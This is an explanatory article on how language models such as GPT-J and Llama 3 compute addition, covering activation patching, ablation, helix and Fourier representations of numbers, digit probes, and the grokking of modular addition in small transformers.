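# How language models add numbers with many small contributions, and whether that can be explained briefly

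## How a language model completes "36+59=": the parts and the tests

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. It learns to add to some extent during training, which adjusts billions of numerical weights to improve its predictions, without anyone programming arithmetic into it. Given "36+59=", a mid-sized model such as Meta's Llama 3 usually ranks "95" first, in one step and without writing out any working. Addition like this is one of the standard cases in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of research that takes trained networks apart to describe their computation. Very many parts of the network each push the output slightly towards 95, and researchers broadly agree that no single part produces it. Whether their combined effect has a short description is still an open question.

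### From text to scores

Before text reaches the network, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, the entries of a fixed vocabulary. Where it makes the cuts matters for arithmetic. In Llama 3 every integer from 0 to 999 is a single token, so "36+59=" becomes four tokens: 36, +, 59 and =. The answer is also one token, so the model can produce it in one prediction. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reports that GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with six billion weights, has single tokens only for integers up to 361. The Qwen and Gemma families split numbers into digits. Llama 3 receives the token 36 as an arbitrary index in a list, without the digits 3 and 6, so anything that links it to 35 or 46 has to come from training.

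Each token position carries a vector, the residual stream, which is 4,096 numbers long in GPT-J. It starts as a learned vector for the token, and every layer adds something to it:

$$r^{l} = r^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l}.$$

Here $r^{l}$ is the vector after layer $l$, $a^{l}$ is the output of attention and $m^{l}$ the output of the feed-forward layer (also called an MLP). Attention consists of heads, 16 per layer in GPT-J, and each head copies information from the current and earlier positions to the current one. Heads are the only route by which anything about 36 can reach the "=" position, where the prediction happens. The feed-forward layer works on each position separately, and it breaks up into neurons:

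$$m = \sum_n h_n v_n, \qquad h_n = \sigma(k_n \cdot x).$$

The neuron compares the incoming vector $x$ with a fixed reading direction $k_n$, applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$ to the match, and adds its fixed writing direction $v_n$ to the stream, scaled by the result. In Llama, the activation $h_n$ is a product of two such readings, but the writing step is the same. The prompt therefore changes only how much of $v_n$ the neuron adds.

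After the last layer, the model compares the vector at "=" with a direction for each token in the vocabulary, which gives each token a score called its logit. Since the final vector is a sum, each logit is also a sum, apart from a rescaling that all the parts share on a given prompt. Suppose, with invented figures, that one neuron adds 0.3 to the logits of all numbers ending in 5, and another adds 0.3 to those of all numbers from 90 to 99. Then 95 gains 0.6, while 85 and 94 gain 0.3 each. Many contributions this small can together decide the answer, because a token's probability is proportional to the exponential of its logit. Twenty neurons that each favour 95 over 94 by 0.3 make 95 about 400 times as probable as 94.

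A neuron in a middle layer can also affect the logits indirectly, because its output becomes part of the input to later neurons. Researchers therefore separate a component's direct effect on the logits from its indirect effect through other components.

### Why addition, and three things it could be

Researchers can list every sum of two whole numbers from 0 to 99, which they can't do with the inputs for most of what a language model does. There are 10,000 of these sums, each with one right answer, so researchers can run them all and draw any neuron's activation as a 100-by-100 picture. Kantamneni and Tegmark ran all 10,000 on three models, with a short instruction before each sum because the bare "a+b=" gave worse results. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B (another open model of similar size) got 77.2%, and Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0%.

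Those scores don't show how the model adds. It might store a table that lists 95 as the answer for the pair (36, 59). Such a table needs 10,000 entries for two-digit numbers and about half a million for all pairs whose sum is a single token in Llama 3, and it is hard to believe that the training text supplied every entry. Or the model might run a general algorithm, such as the school method (6 plus 9 is 15, write 5, carry 1) or the rotation of numbers around circles that Kantamneni and Tegmark propose. Or it might combine partial rules, none of which is enough to add two numbers on its own. "The answer ends in 5" leaves ten candidates below 100, "the answer lies between 90 and 99" also leaves ten, and only 95 satisfies both. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) defends this last explanation, which it calls a "bag of heuristics".

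The natural way to test these accounts is to disable parts of the model, because each account implies a different result. If the model looks up sums in a table, deleting one entry should ruin one sum and spare the rest. If it carries digits, damaging the carrying step should ruin every sum with a carry. If it combines many partial rules, removing one should make it slightly less certain of many sums.

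### Changing the inside of a model

Activation patching swaps a component's output for its output on another prompt. Run "21+17=" and store what one feed-forward layer produced, then run "36+59=" with the stored output in place of the real one: if probability moves from 95 towards 38, that layer carried something on which the answer depends. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, scored the shift with a formula that later groups kept. With $P$ for probabilities before the swap and $P^*$ for those after it, the effect in this example is

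$$E = \tfrac12\left[\frac{P^*(38)-P(38)}{P(38)} + \frac{P(95)-P^*(95)}{P^*(95)}\right].$$

Both terms are ratios whose denominators can be tiny, so their values can be enormous and their absolute size means little. The ranking of components seems more reliable, since Nikankin and colleagues found the same top components when they applied the measure to logits. Kantamneni and Tegmark patch in the other direction. They put a vector from the original sum, such as the vector for 36, into a run on an altered sum, such as "21+59=", and measure how much of the logit for 95 this restores.

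Ablation removes a component's contribution without replacing it with the contribution from another particular sum. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, for example by switching off a neuron during "36+59=" to test whether the model still ranks 95 first. However, an activation of exactly zero may never occur when the model runs normally, a concern that *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also raises. Mean ablation sets the activation to its average over many prompts, so on "36+59=" the neuron contributes what it would for a typical sum. This disrupts the model less, but it preserves whatever all the prompts share, such as the information that a number should come next, so it tests only for what is particular to 36 and 59.

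Faithfulness measures how much of the full model's behaviour remains when a chosen set of components, called a circuit, runs normally and everything else is ablated. For "36+59=", this means checking whether 95 is still the model's top answer. Nikankin and colleagues divide the logit of the right answer by the highest logit of any token, then rescale the result so that the full model gets 1 and a model with everything ablated gets 0. Their circuits in Llama-3-8B score 0.96 on average over the four basic operations.

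An average faithfulness of 0.96 is not an accuracy, because a circuit can score 0.96 on a prompt and still give the wrong answer. Suppose the ablated floor is 0.5 and, with only the circuit running, 95 has a logit of 19.6 and 94 has a logit of 20. The ratio is 0.98 and the faithfulness is 0.96, but the model answers 94. The average doesn't mean that this happens often. *All for One* (Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition, the share of prompts the reduced model gets right among those the full model gets right, which would count this imaginary case as a failure. Faithfulness also depends on the values fed to everything outside the circuit. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) takes these values from an altered prompt, so the rest of the network pushes the output toward a wrong answer. Faithfulness figures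 from different papers therefore aren't directly comparable.

These groups also mostly study prompts that the model already answers correctly. For GPT-J, this excludes about a fifth of two-digit additions, so the resulting circuits describe how it reaches correct answers.

### Who does what

In 2023, Stolfo and colleagues made what they believed was the first attempt to apply mechanistic interpretability to mathematical reasoning in this kind of model. They posed questions in words, of the form "How much is 36 plus 59?", each preceded by two worked examples. They then patched whole attention and feed-forward layers at each position, mainly in GPT-J. Patching had large effects in the first feed-forward layer at the two numbers and, at the last position, in attention layers 11–18 and feed-forward layers around layer 20. They suggested that early layers process the numbers, attention carries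 them to the last position, and late feed-forward layers turn them into an answer.

A large effect at layer 20 could still mean only that the layer was passing the operands along. To check this, the paper used pairs of sums with different numbers and the same result, such as 25+7 and 14+18. For 36+59, a matching sum would be 41+54. Swapping a component that holds the operands should still have an effect, while swapping one that holds the result should have none, since both results are 95. In GPT-J, the feed-forward layers in the second half of the network, at the last position, accounted for 40.2% of the total feed-forward effect (on a logarithmic scale) when results differed, and for 4.4% when they matched. The pattern of attention effects hardly changed. In Pythia 2.8B, the feed-forward shares were 43.2% and 5.8%. The original LLaMA 7B showed a similar fall, though its tokenizer splits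 numbers into digits and the test there covered only one-digit results.

They also checked whether these late layers handle any output that is a number. The late layers' share was 8.7% when the model only had to retrieve a number already in the prompt, and 4.2% for factual questions. So these layers have something to do with calculating, but the experiment couldn't show what they do. It also couldn't show which heads did the carrying, because each attention layer was patched as a whole.

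Nikankin and colleagues found that six attention heads are enough for addition in Llama-3-8B, with a faithfulness of 0.97. Three of them serve all four operations, and each attends to one token: a head in layer 16 to the first operand, one in layer 15 to the second, and one in layer 2 to the operator. Blocking information from earlier tokens into those positions made no difference, so the heads copy information about the token itself. The 59 position therefore holds no partial sum, but it does hold more than the token's identity, because some neurons in the first feed-forward layer respond to numerical properties. One is active for numbers that end in 8, and another for numbers above 100. Nikankin and colleagues also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the answer from the residual stream. The probes succeeded only at the last position, and only from layer 16 on.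 Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, trained their own probes on Llama-3-8B and likewise restricted their search for neurons to the last position from layer 16.

Mamidanna and colleagues studied the same model by removing as much of it as they could. For the first 15 layers, they replaced the vector at each position with an average over prompts that share that token but have different operands, which erases anything the position could have picked up about the other numbers. They then let the last position take information from the others only in layers 15 and 16, and after that only from itself and the start of the text. On three-number additions, the stripped model kept 99.5% of the full model's correct answers. The few heads that mattered included the two operand heads that Nikankin and colleagues had found, which is decent evidence that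 neither result is an artefact of its method. This doesn't contradict the finding of an operator head in layer 2, because the averages keep the operator fixed, so the test can't show when "+" gets copied. The stripped model did worse on two-number sums like 36+59, at 85.4%, and the figure for Llama-3.1-8B was 77.1%. It failed almost completely on word problems and Python code, so the full model must use more than this route for those.

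### Three meanings of "distributed"

People often call this computation distributed, which can mean at least three things: many components matter across the whole task, many are active on each prompt, or no component matters much alone.

How many components matter across all sums, how many are active on one sum, and whether removing one breaks the answer are separate questions. A stored table with one neuron per pair of numbers would have 10,000 neurons that matter, but only one would be active on "36+59=", and removing it would destroy the answer. A compact carrying algorithm might have five components, all active and necessary on every sum. If two identical neurons can each do the same job, removing one has no effect, even though removing both would break the answer. This is why Arora and colleagues also report completeness, which tests what the model can still do when the circuit is ablated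 and everything else runs.

The evidence is fairly clear that covering the whole task takes thousands of neurons, though these are a small share of the model's total. Nikankin and colleagues needed about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers for each operation, roughly 1.5% of the neurons in a layer. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark kept 4,587 neurons, 1% of the total, and the model still completed 80% of the prompts. The count also depends on the unit. Arora and colleagues, working on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, got circuits about 100 times smaller when they counted neuron activations than when they counted coordinates of the feed-forward layers' output. Stolfo and colleagues had called those coordinates neurons.

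It is harder to determine how many neurons take part in one particular sum. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 rule neurons per layer, about 450 across the layers concerned, brought accuracy close to zero. But the number of neurons that must be switched off to make a sum fail may differ from the number that help produce the answer.

Copying the operands is far more fragile than the stage in which neurons apply rules to them. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons of one rule type, accuracy on the sums to which that rule applied fell by 29 points on average, from about 95%, so the model still got most of them right. When Mamidanna and colleagues stopped the last position in Llama-3-8B from attending to the operands or the operator in layer 15, and changed nothing else, performance dropped sharply on every kind of arithmetic they tried.

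## How numbers are represented: a line and circles of several periods

When attention heads copy 36 and 59 to the "=" position, they copy what the model has stored at each number's token. To be useful for addition, this representation should make 36 resemble 37 in size and 46 in last digit. Since 2024, several groups have looked for this representation and described it as a straight line, a set of decimal digits, or a few waves. These descriptions overlap more than the papers' titles suggest.

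### The formula, with 36 and 59 on it

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the vector $h_a$ at the token for a number $a$ is approximately a sum of nine fixed directions, each scaled by a simple function of $a$:

$$h_a \approx u\,a + \sum_{T\in\{2,5,10,100\}} \left[c_T \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T} + s_T \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\right].$$

Here $u$, $c_T$ and $s_T$ are vectors with the same dimension as the residual stream, and they differ from layer to layer. The first term places the numbers along a line. Each cosine and sine pair places them around a circle of period $T$, the number of steps after which the position repeats. With one circle and one line, the points 0, 1, 2 and so on would trace an ordinary helix, like the thread of a screw. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the version with four circles and one shared line a generalized helix.

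The number $a$ sits on the circle of period $T$ at an angle of 360° times $a/T$, less any full turns. On the circle of period 10, 36 sits at 216°, six tenths of the way around, and so do 46 and 96. The number 59 sits at 324°.

| Period | What the angle gives | 36 | 59 | 95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | even or odd | 0° | 180° | 180° |
| 5 | remainder after division by 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° |
| 10 | last digit | 216° | 324° | 180° |
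| 100 | position between 0 and 99 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° |

In every row, the angles of 36 and 59 add up to the angle of 95, ignoring full turns, and the Clock algorithm would use this fact.

The "circle" of period 2 is just two opposite points, because $\sin(\pi a)$ is zero for every whole number $a$. So only eight of the formula's nine terms contribute, and the fit to GPT-J did give the period-2 sine term a negligible size.

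Why would a model want several circles, when the one of period 100 already gives every number from 0 to 99 its own place? Neighbours on that circle are only 3.6° apart, about 0.06 of a radius, so a little noise in the vector could turn 59 into 58 or 60. On the circle of period 10, neighbours are 36° apart, and on the circle of period 2 they are at opposite ends. A short period separates 59 from 58 reliably but can't tell it from 49 or 69, which the long period and the line can do. (In GPT-J the circles with longer periods are also larger, which offsets some of this.)

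### Finding the periods in GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark found the periods with a Fourier transform, which breaks a sequence of values into waves and gives the size of each. They ran GPT-J on the integers up to 360 and took the residual stream after the first layer, where each of the 4,096 coordinates has one value per number. They applied the transform to each coordinate and averaged the wave sizes over all coordinates. Most waves were small, but those with periods 2, 5 and 10 stood out.

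The choice of 100 as a period is less well supported. The researchers were wary of long waves in the spectrum, and chose $T=100$ partly because that component was large and partly because people write numbers in base 10. The spike at period 2 is also uncertain, since it appeared when they analysed 360 numbers and vanished with 361. Its disappearance may be an effect of the method, because a Fourier transform of 361 values contains only waves whose period is 361 divided by a whole number, and none of those has a period of exactly 2. The researchers list this sensitivity as a limitation and rely on later tests to show that period 2 matters.

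The straight line came from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. For numbers from 0 to 99, the position along the first of these directions rises almost in proportion to the number. At 100 it jumps, so GPT-J seems to store three-digit numbers differently. The helix describes only the numbers from 0 to 99, which include both operands and the answer in 36+59.

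They then fitted the formula layer by layer. The model reads from left to right, so the vector at the first number can't depend on the second, and each layer has 100 different vectors to fit, one for each number from 0 to 99. After reducing these to 100 principal components, they used linear regression to find the nine directions that best reproduce them. "Nine parameters" therefore means nine numbers to describe each $a$, while the directions contain 9 × 4,096 fitted values.

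### Does the model use the helix?

A formula can match a vector closely and still miss the part the model uses, so the main test was causal. Kantamneni and Tegmark again patched 36 into an altered sum such as "21+59=", but with the vector that the formula gives for 36. If the formula keeps what GPT-J needs, the logit of 95 should rise about as much as it does with the real vector. They averaged the rise over 100 pairs of sums and compared the helix with four alternatives:

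- the real vector, which marks the most that any fit could be expected to restore
- the first nine principal components of the real vector
- the four circles without the line
- a polynomial in $a$ with nine terms.

PCA is a strong baseline because no other nine directions reproduce the vectors more closely. A helix that beats it must therefore keep more of what matters for the sum, even though it copies the vector less well. The comparison also covered five other tasks. The table shows how much each method raises the logit of the right answer, as a share of the rise with the real vector, at the layer where that method did best.

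| Task | Helix | Circles only | PCA | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 86% | 82% | 74% | 37% |
| a − 23 | 95% | 88% | 83% | 39% |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 83% | 78% | 96% | 83% |
| a × 1.5 | 66% | 62% | 85% | 62% |
| a modulo 2 | 113% | 114% | 102% | 90% |
| x − a = 0, find x | 68% | 65% | 71% | 44% |

The shares above 100% for *a* modulo 2 reflect small differences, since the real vector raises the logit by only 0.98, compared with 8.34 for addition. For addition, the helix clearly beats PCA, but the circles alone do nearly as well as the helix, so the line adds little. This may be partly because a straight line and a sine wave of period 100 are strongly correlated from 0 to 99, and their fitted directions overlap.

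Three controls make it unlikely that the formula works only because it is flexible. When Kantamneni and Tegmark shuffled the order of the numbers before fitting, the resulting "helix" had no causal effect. When they fitted on 80% of the numbers and patched with the other 20%, the helix and the circles still beat PCA. When they fitted the circle of period 100 without any number ending in 3, the missing numbers fell roughly where they should, with 93 between 89 and 95. Erasing the helix's directions from the real vectors also hurt addition about as much as erasing the whole vector. The patching results for the operands also held in Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

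The helix did worse than PCA on division, on multiplication by 1.5 and on solving x − a = 0. The equation is the most informative case, because solving it requires only copying $a$, yet the helix restores just 68% of the real vector's effect. Some of what GPT-J uses to identify a number must therefore lie outside the nine directions. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that there may be further structure for other tasks but stand by the helix for addition. Their results support that claim, though the helix restores only 86% of the logit rise there.

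### Rough size and exact remainder in GPT-2

The idea that a model handles a number's rough size separately from its remainders appeared earlier in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024). They trained GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, further on sums of numbers up to 260, phrased as questions such as "Put together 15 and 93". It then got 99.74% of unseen sums right. They also measured how each layer's output changed the logits of all possible answers. For 15+93, one late feed-forward layer raised the logits of all even numbers, while most of the feed-forward layers favoured numbers close to the answer, 108.

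Their Fourier transform ran over the logits of the candidate answers, so it describes how the model scores each answer. Waves with periods near 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 stood out, and the feed-forward layers also had strong waves with long periods. On whole numbers, a wave of period 2.5 repeats every 5 steps, so it also depends on the remainder after division by 5. The sum of the five largest waves peaked at 108. To settle the answer alone, a wave of period 520 would have to peak exactly at 108, which is hard to learn. When short waves separate 108 from nearby numbers, the long wave only has to favour the right region.

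To test this, they removed the long waves from every layer's output, which cut accuracy to 5.9%. Removing the waves with periods of about 10 or less cut it to 27.1%. The feed-forward layers depended mainly on long waves, and the attention layers on short ones. Removing long waves from only the feed-forward layers cut accuracy to 35.9%, while removing them from only attention left it at 99.1%. Removing short waves from only attention cut accuracy to 78.4%, while removing them from only the feed-forward layers left it at 98.1%. The errors fit this pattern. When the feed-forward layers lost their long waves, wrong answers were off by 10, 50 or 100 but had the right last digit. When attention lost its short waves, wrong answers were off by less than 6.

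Zhou and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in GPT-2 approximate the size of the answer and attention computes its remainders. Later evidence supports the distinction between size and remainder better than it supports this split between components. Kantamneni and Tegmark find that feed-forward layers in GPT-J do most of the computation for both, and the GPT-2 model had just been trained intensively on one task.

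The experiments by Zhou and colleagues on pre-training, the general training on text that precedes any specific task, are probably the most useful part of their work today. The same GPT-2-XL architecture, trained on the sums from a random start, reached only 94.44% accuracy. Its answers were often off by one, and its number vectors and logits showed no spikes at short periods. The smaller GPT-2 reached 53.95% from a random start. When they gave it GPT-2's pre-trained token vectors, kept those fixed and trained everything else from scratch, it reached 100% with each of five random seeds. So pre-training the token vectors on ordinary text was enough to make exact addition learnable.

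### Digits

In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2025) began by testing Llama 3 8B on 5,000 sums of seven numbers, and most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. Across sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of errors affected a single digit of the answer. If the model kept numbers as positions on a line and added with some noise, most errors would be small, such as 94 or 96 for 95. When the model had to pick the larger of two numbers that differed in only one digit, it erred 6% of the time if that was the units digit, 3% for the tens and 8% for the hundreds. On a noisy line, numbers a few units apart should be much harder to compare than numbers hundreds apart.

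The pattern also appears in larger models. Levy and Geva found that most of GPT-4o's errors on sums of fifteen numbers were multiples of 10. On their own sums, Zhou and colleagues report the same for 93% of GPT-J's errors and all of GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's. These errors are good evidence that models track the last digit separately from the sum's size, but they don't show how.

Levy and Geva trained circular probes to read each decimal digit of a number from the residual stream. Each probe maps the residual stream to two numbers, trained to match the cosine and sine of the digit's angle on a circle of ten. For 36, the tens probe's target is 108° and the units probe's is 216°. The digits are then combined to estimate the whole number. On numbers below 2,000 that the probes hadn't seen, this method got every digit right 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, averaged over the layers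 from the third on. The same method reached 67% and 72% in base 5, and 16% or less in the other small bases. A single circle with 2,000 places, covering the whole range, gave the right number at most 1% of the time. The Llama result is more surprising, since Mistral's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits and Llama's does not.

The probes can't distinguish a circle for the tens digit from a circle of period 100. On the first, 30 and 39 share one angle, 108°, and on the second they are 32.4° apart. But if a probe turns the circle of period 100 back by 16.2°, the numbers 30 to 39 fall between 91.8° and 124.2°, all closer to 108° than to the angle of any other tens digit, so rounding to the nearest digit gives 3 every time. Kantamneni and Tegmark themselves describe decimal digits as a helix with periods 10, 100 and so on. In their test, 93 landed between 89 and 95, which slightly favours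 a smooth circle over a stepped one, although they had fitted a smooth circle to begin with.

Levy and Geva also tried to change digits inside the model. They gave Llama 3 8B prompts such as "375+0=", which it normally completes with 375, and at layer 3 reversed the vector along the two directions of one probe. This should add 5 to the digit, wrapping around after 9, so reversing the tens gives 325. The model produced exactly the intended number in 15% of cases for the hundreds digit, 10% for the tens and 15% for the units, and about half of the answers came close. A similar edit along a straight-line direction succeeded in less than 1% of cases, so the circles have some causal role. The evidence is modest because the edit usually failed to produce the exact number and because they had to enlarge the reversed component 19-fold, a factor they chose by search. They acknowledge that the model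 may hold several redundant representations, or that some information may have moved on before layer 3.

### The line by itself

*Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (Zhu, Dai and Sui, 2024) gives evidence that models represent numbers along a line. The researchers trained linear probes on LLaMA-2 and Mistral-7B to predict the base-2 logarithm of a number in an addition question, for numbers of 2 to 10 digits. The predictions correlated very strongly with the true values at every layer, and nonlinear probes did no better.

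A high correlation is easy to reach on this range, though. If numbers of each length are equally common and evenly spread, the number of digits alone accounts for about 99% of the variation in the logarithm. The paper's plots suggest that early layers contain little more than the number of digits, since the probe's predictions from these layers were nearly the same for all numbers of the same length. Predictions from middle layers were better, but at every layer fewer than half came within 1% of the true value.

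They also pushed the residual stream along the probe's direction in six middle layers of Mistral, and the model then gave a larger answer in 73% of cases. This shows that the model uses information about size, but because any larger answer counted, it doesn't show that the model uses size to add. Another of their experiments suggests that the model represents numbers digit by digit. In the sum 5678+1234, they replaced the activation at the token 6 with one from a run on 9999, and the answer became 7212, which is 5978+1234. This result is less surprising in Mistral, which gives each digit its own token, than it would be in Llama.

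A preliminary check by Kantamneni and Tegmark suggests that the line alone is too imprecise for adding two-digit numbers. They fitted a line to GPT-J's vectors for 0 to 99, and the fit was excellent, with an $R^2$ of 0.997. They then added the positions of two numbers on the line and looked for the nearest number. For sums below 100, this was right less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80% of the time. Over that range, an $R^2$ of 0.997 leaves a typical error of about 1.6, and neighbouring numbers are only 1 apart.

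These accounts are compatible if none is taken as complete. The helix contains a line, and its circle of period 100 also tracks size, so linear probes will find a direction that tracks size. The helix's circles of period 10 and 100 yield the digits that Levy and Geva read off. In the waves that Zhou and colleagues found in GPT-2's logits, the long ones correspond to size and the short ones to remainder. Something like the break at 100 also appears in Llama 3 8B, where Levy and Geva plotted the vectors for 0 to 999 and saw two arcs, one made of the numbers 0 to 99. The accounts conflict over whether the line is precise enough to add with, and the evidence is against it.

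### Where the circles come from

Language models aren't explicitly trained to put numbers on circles. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), whose team includes all four people who wrote the GPT-2 paper, looked for the origin of the circles and found that one part of the pattern is nearly universal. Spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 appear in the token vectors of GPT-2, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, in models that don't use the standard attention design, and in GloVe and FastText, older methods that assign a vector to each word. The spikes appear even without a model, in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text, presumably because writers favour round numbers.

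A spike, then, doesn't show that a model can use the remainder. The spike at period 10 measures how far apart the average vectors for the ten last digits are. To read off the last digit of 36, its vector must also lie closer to those of 46 and 96 than to those of 35 and 37, in at least some directions. Fu and colleagues prove that the first doesn't guarantee the second, using a one-dimensional example:

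$$e(n) = A\,(n \bmod 10) + B\,\lfloor n/10 \rfloor.$$

With $A=1$ and $B=0.001$, 36 lies at 6.003 and 46 at 6.004, so numbers with the same last digit cluster together and a linear classifier can tell the digits apart. With $B=100$, 36 lies at 306, 37 at 307 and 46 at 406. The last digits now cycle from 0 to 9 along the line, and for the numbers 0 to 999 no linear classifier gets more than 10.9% right, while guessing gets 10%. The spike at period 10 is the same in both cases, because $B$ shifts the average of every digit by the same amount. A spike at period 10 therefore doesn't guarantee that a linear classifier can tell the digits apart, but with no power at period 10 or its harmonics, a linear classifier can do no better than chance.

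This also happens in real networks. Fu and colleagues trained several models of about 300 million weights on the same 10 billion tokens of web text, then trained linear probes to predict a number's remainder from its token vector. They scored the probes from 0 for guessing to 100 for perfect prediction. For the last digit, the probe scored 85 on a transformer, the architecture of GPT-J and Llama. It scored about 0 on an LSTM, an older recurrent network, although the LSTM had a larger spike at period 10 than the transformer. When they added residual connections to the LSTM, so that each layer adds to a running vector as in a transformer, the score rose to 39.

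Next they altered the training text, always with the transformer, and the spikes survived every change.

| Change to the training text | Score for the last digit |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| At most 8 numbers visible together | 77.2 |
| Text cut into windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most 1 number visible at a time | 45.0 |
| Text cut into windows of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Number sequences swapped in from other documents | 28.8 |
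| Each number replaced by a random draw, overall frequencies kept | about 0 |

Usable remainders therefore come from both the words around numbers and the other numbers nearby, and no single source of information accounts for all of the effect. The optimizer, the rule that turns errors into weight changes, matters less and in no consistent direction. The transformer scored 85.4 with Muon and 72.1 with the more common AdamW, while Mamba-2, a recurrent model, did slightly better with AdamW. When the unaltered model and the one trained on randomly drawn numbers were both trained further on long additions, the unaltered model learned faster. This is consistent with the idea that usable remainders help with addition, but the second model had also lost everything else about numbers, so the difference may have another cause.

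The tokenizer matters most when a model learns from arithmetic alone. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on sums with operands of up to nine digits, which the tokenizer cuts into groups of three. Each token of the answer is then the sum of two tokens, plus any carry, modulo 1000. Since 1000 is 2³ × 5³, learning remainders modulo 1000 pushes a model to represent remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10, and the probes for these were near perfect with both optimizers. When every operand and answer fitted into one token, the numbers never wrapped around, the probes stayed near chance, and the spectrum depended on the random seed. This probably explains why GPT-2-XL, trained from scratch on one-token sums in the 2024 study, developed no circles. It also suggests that Llama 3's circles came from the rest of its training text, not from practice on sums like 36+59.

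The number base also affects which remainders are readable. Training on six-digit sums in base 15 gave readable remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15, instead of the 2, 5 and 10 found in base 10. Training in base 16 gave no readable remainders. Fu and colleagues think this is because 10 and 15 split into two factors with no common divisor and 16 doesn't. That is hard to reconcile with their argument about tokens, because a remainder modulo 16 also determines the remainder modulo 2. The base-16 result therefore remains partly unexplained.

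Fu and colleagues probed eight pre-trained models for the remainders of numbers, from GPT-2 with 124 million weights to DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion, and the scores for division by 2, 5 and 10 were all above 98. Larger models also encoded remainders for which the helix has no circle. Llama 3 8B scored 99.8 for division by 3 but no better than chance for 7, where DeepSeek-V3 scored 84.4. Reading a remainder off a vector doesn't show that the model adds with it, and Kantamneni and Tegmark's patching tests covered only the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. Neither study therefore shows whether Llama uses a number's remainder modulo 3 when it completes "36+59=".

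## How small networks add on a circle with many neurons

The circles in GPT-J and Llama 3 give each number a position, but the model still has to turn the positions of 36 and 59 into the position of 95. Researchers understand this step best in small networks, usually with a single layer, trained from scratch on modular addition. Such a network receives two numbers from 0 to p−1 and must output the remainder when their sum is divided by p, usually a prime such as 113. With p = 113, 36+59 gives 95, but 70+59 gives 16, because 129 wraps around past 113. Circles suit this task because they wrap around in the same way.

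### Adding two angles

Suppose the numbers 0 to p−1 go around a circle k times, so that each number is k/p of a full turn from the next. The whole number k is the circle's frequency. The operands a and b and a candidate answer c then sit at the angles

$$\alpha=\frac{2\pi k a}{p},\qquad \beta=\frac{2\pi k b}{p},\qquad \gamma=\frac{2\pi k c}{p}.$$

The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine. To add two angles, it can use the standard identities

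$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta,$$
$$\sin(\alpha+\beta)=\sin\alpha\cos\beta+\cos\alpha\sin\beta.$$

Take the circle of period 10 again (p = 10, k = 1), with 36 at 216° and 59 at 324°. Their cosines are −0.81 and 0.81, and both sines are −0.59. The angle-addition identities give a cosine of −0.65 − 0.35 = −1 and a sine of −0.48 + 0.48 = 0. These are the coordinates of the point at 180°, which is the position of 36 + 59 = 95.

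The network then has to compare this point with every candidate answer:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)\cos\gamma+\sin(\alpha+\beta)\sin\gamma=\cos(\alpha+\beta-\gamma)=\cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}.$$

This score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. The comparison is easy for a network because cos γ and sin γ are constants for each candidate, so the network can store them as output weights. Computing the products in the identities is harder because both factors change with the prompt.

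One circle is again not enough, because with p = 113 the best wrong candidate scores 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. If the network adds the scores from several frequencies, the waves all peak together only at the right answer. With frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 weighted equally, the right answer, 95, scores 5 and the closest wrong answers, 79 and 111, score 2.59.

### The network that revealed the algorithm

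Those five frequencies come from a real network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 neurons on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorised those pairs but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the others right, a delayed improvement called grokking. Because the network never saw those other pairs in training, a stored table can't explain its correct answers.

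They then looked for the algorithm in the weights. The weights from neurons to logits were closely approximated using ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, which left out less than 0.55% of the weights' size. Along these directions, multiples of cos(α+β) and sin(α+β) accounted for 93% to 98% of the variation in the neurons' activations. For 433 of the 512 individual neurons, a quadratic formula in the cosines and sines of a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in activation. Frequency 14, for example, had 44 such neurons.

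To test whether the network depended on this structure, they replaced or removed parts of it and measured the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the right answer. Guessing evenly among 113 numbers gives a loss of 4.7, and the intact network's loss was 0.00000024.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| 433 neurons replaced by their quadratic formulas | 0.00000025 |
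| Neurons' output reduced to the ten directions | 0.00000012 |
| Logits reduced to the five frequencies | 0.00000007 |
| The ten directions removed from neurons' output | 5.27 |

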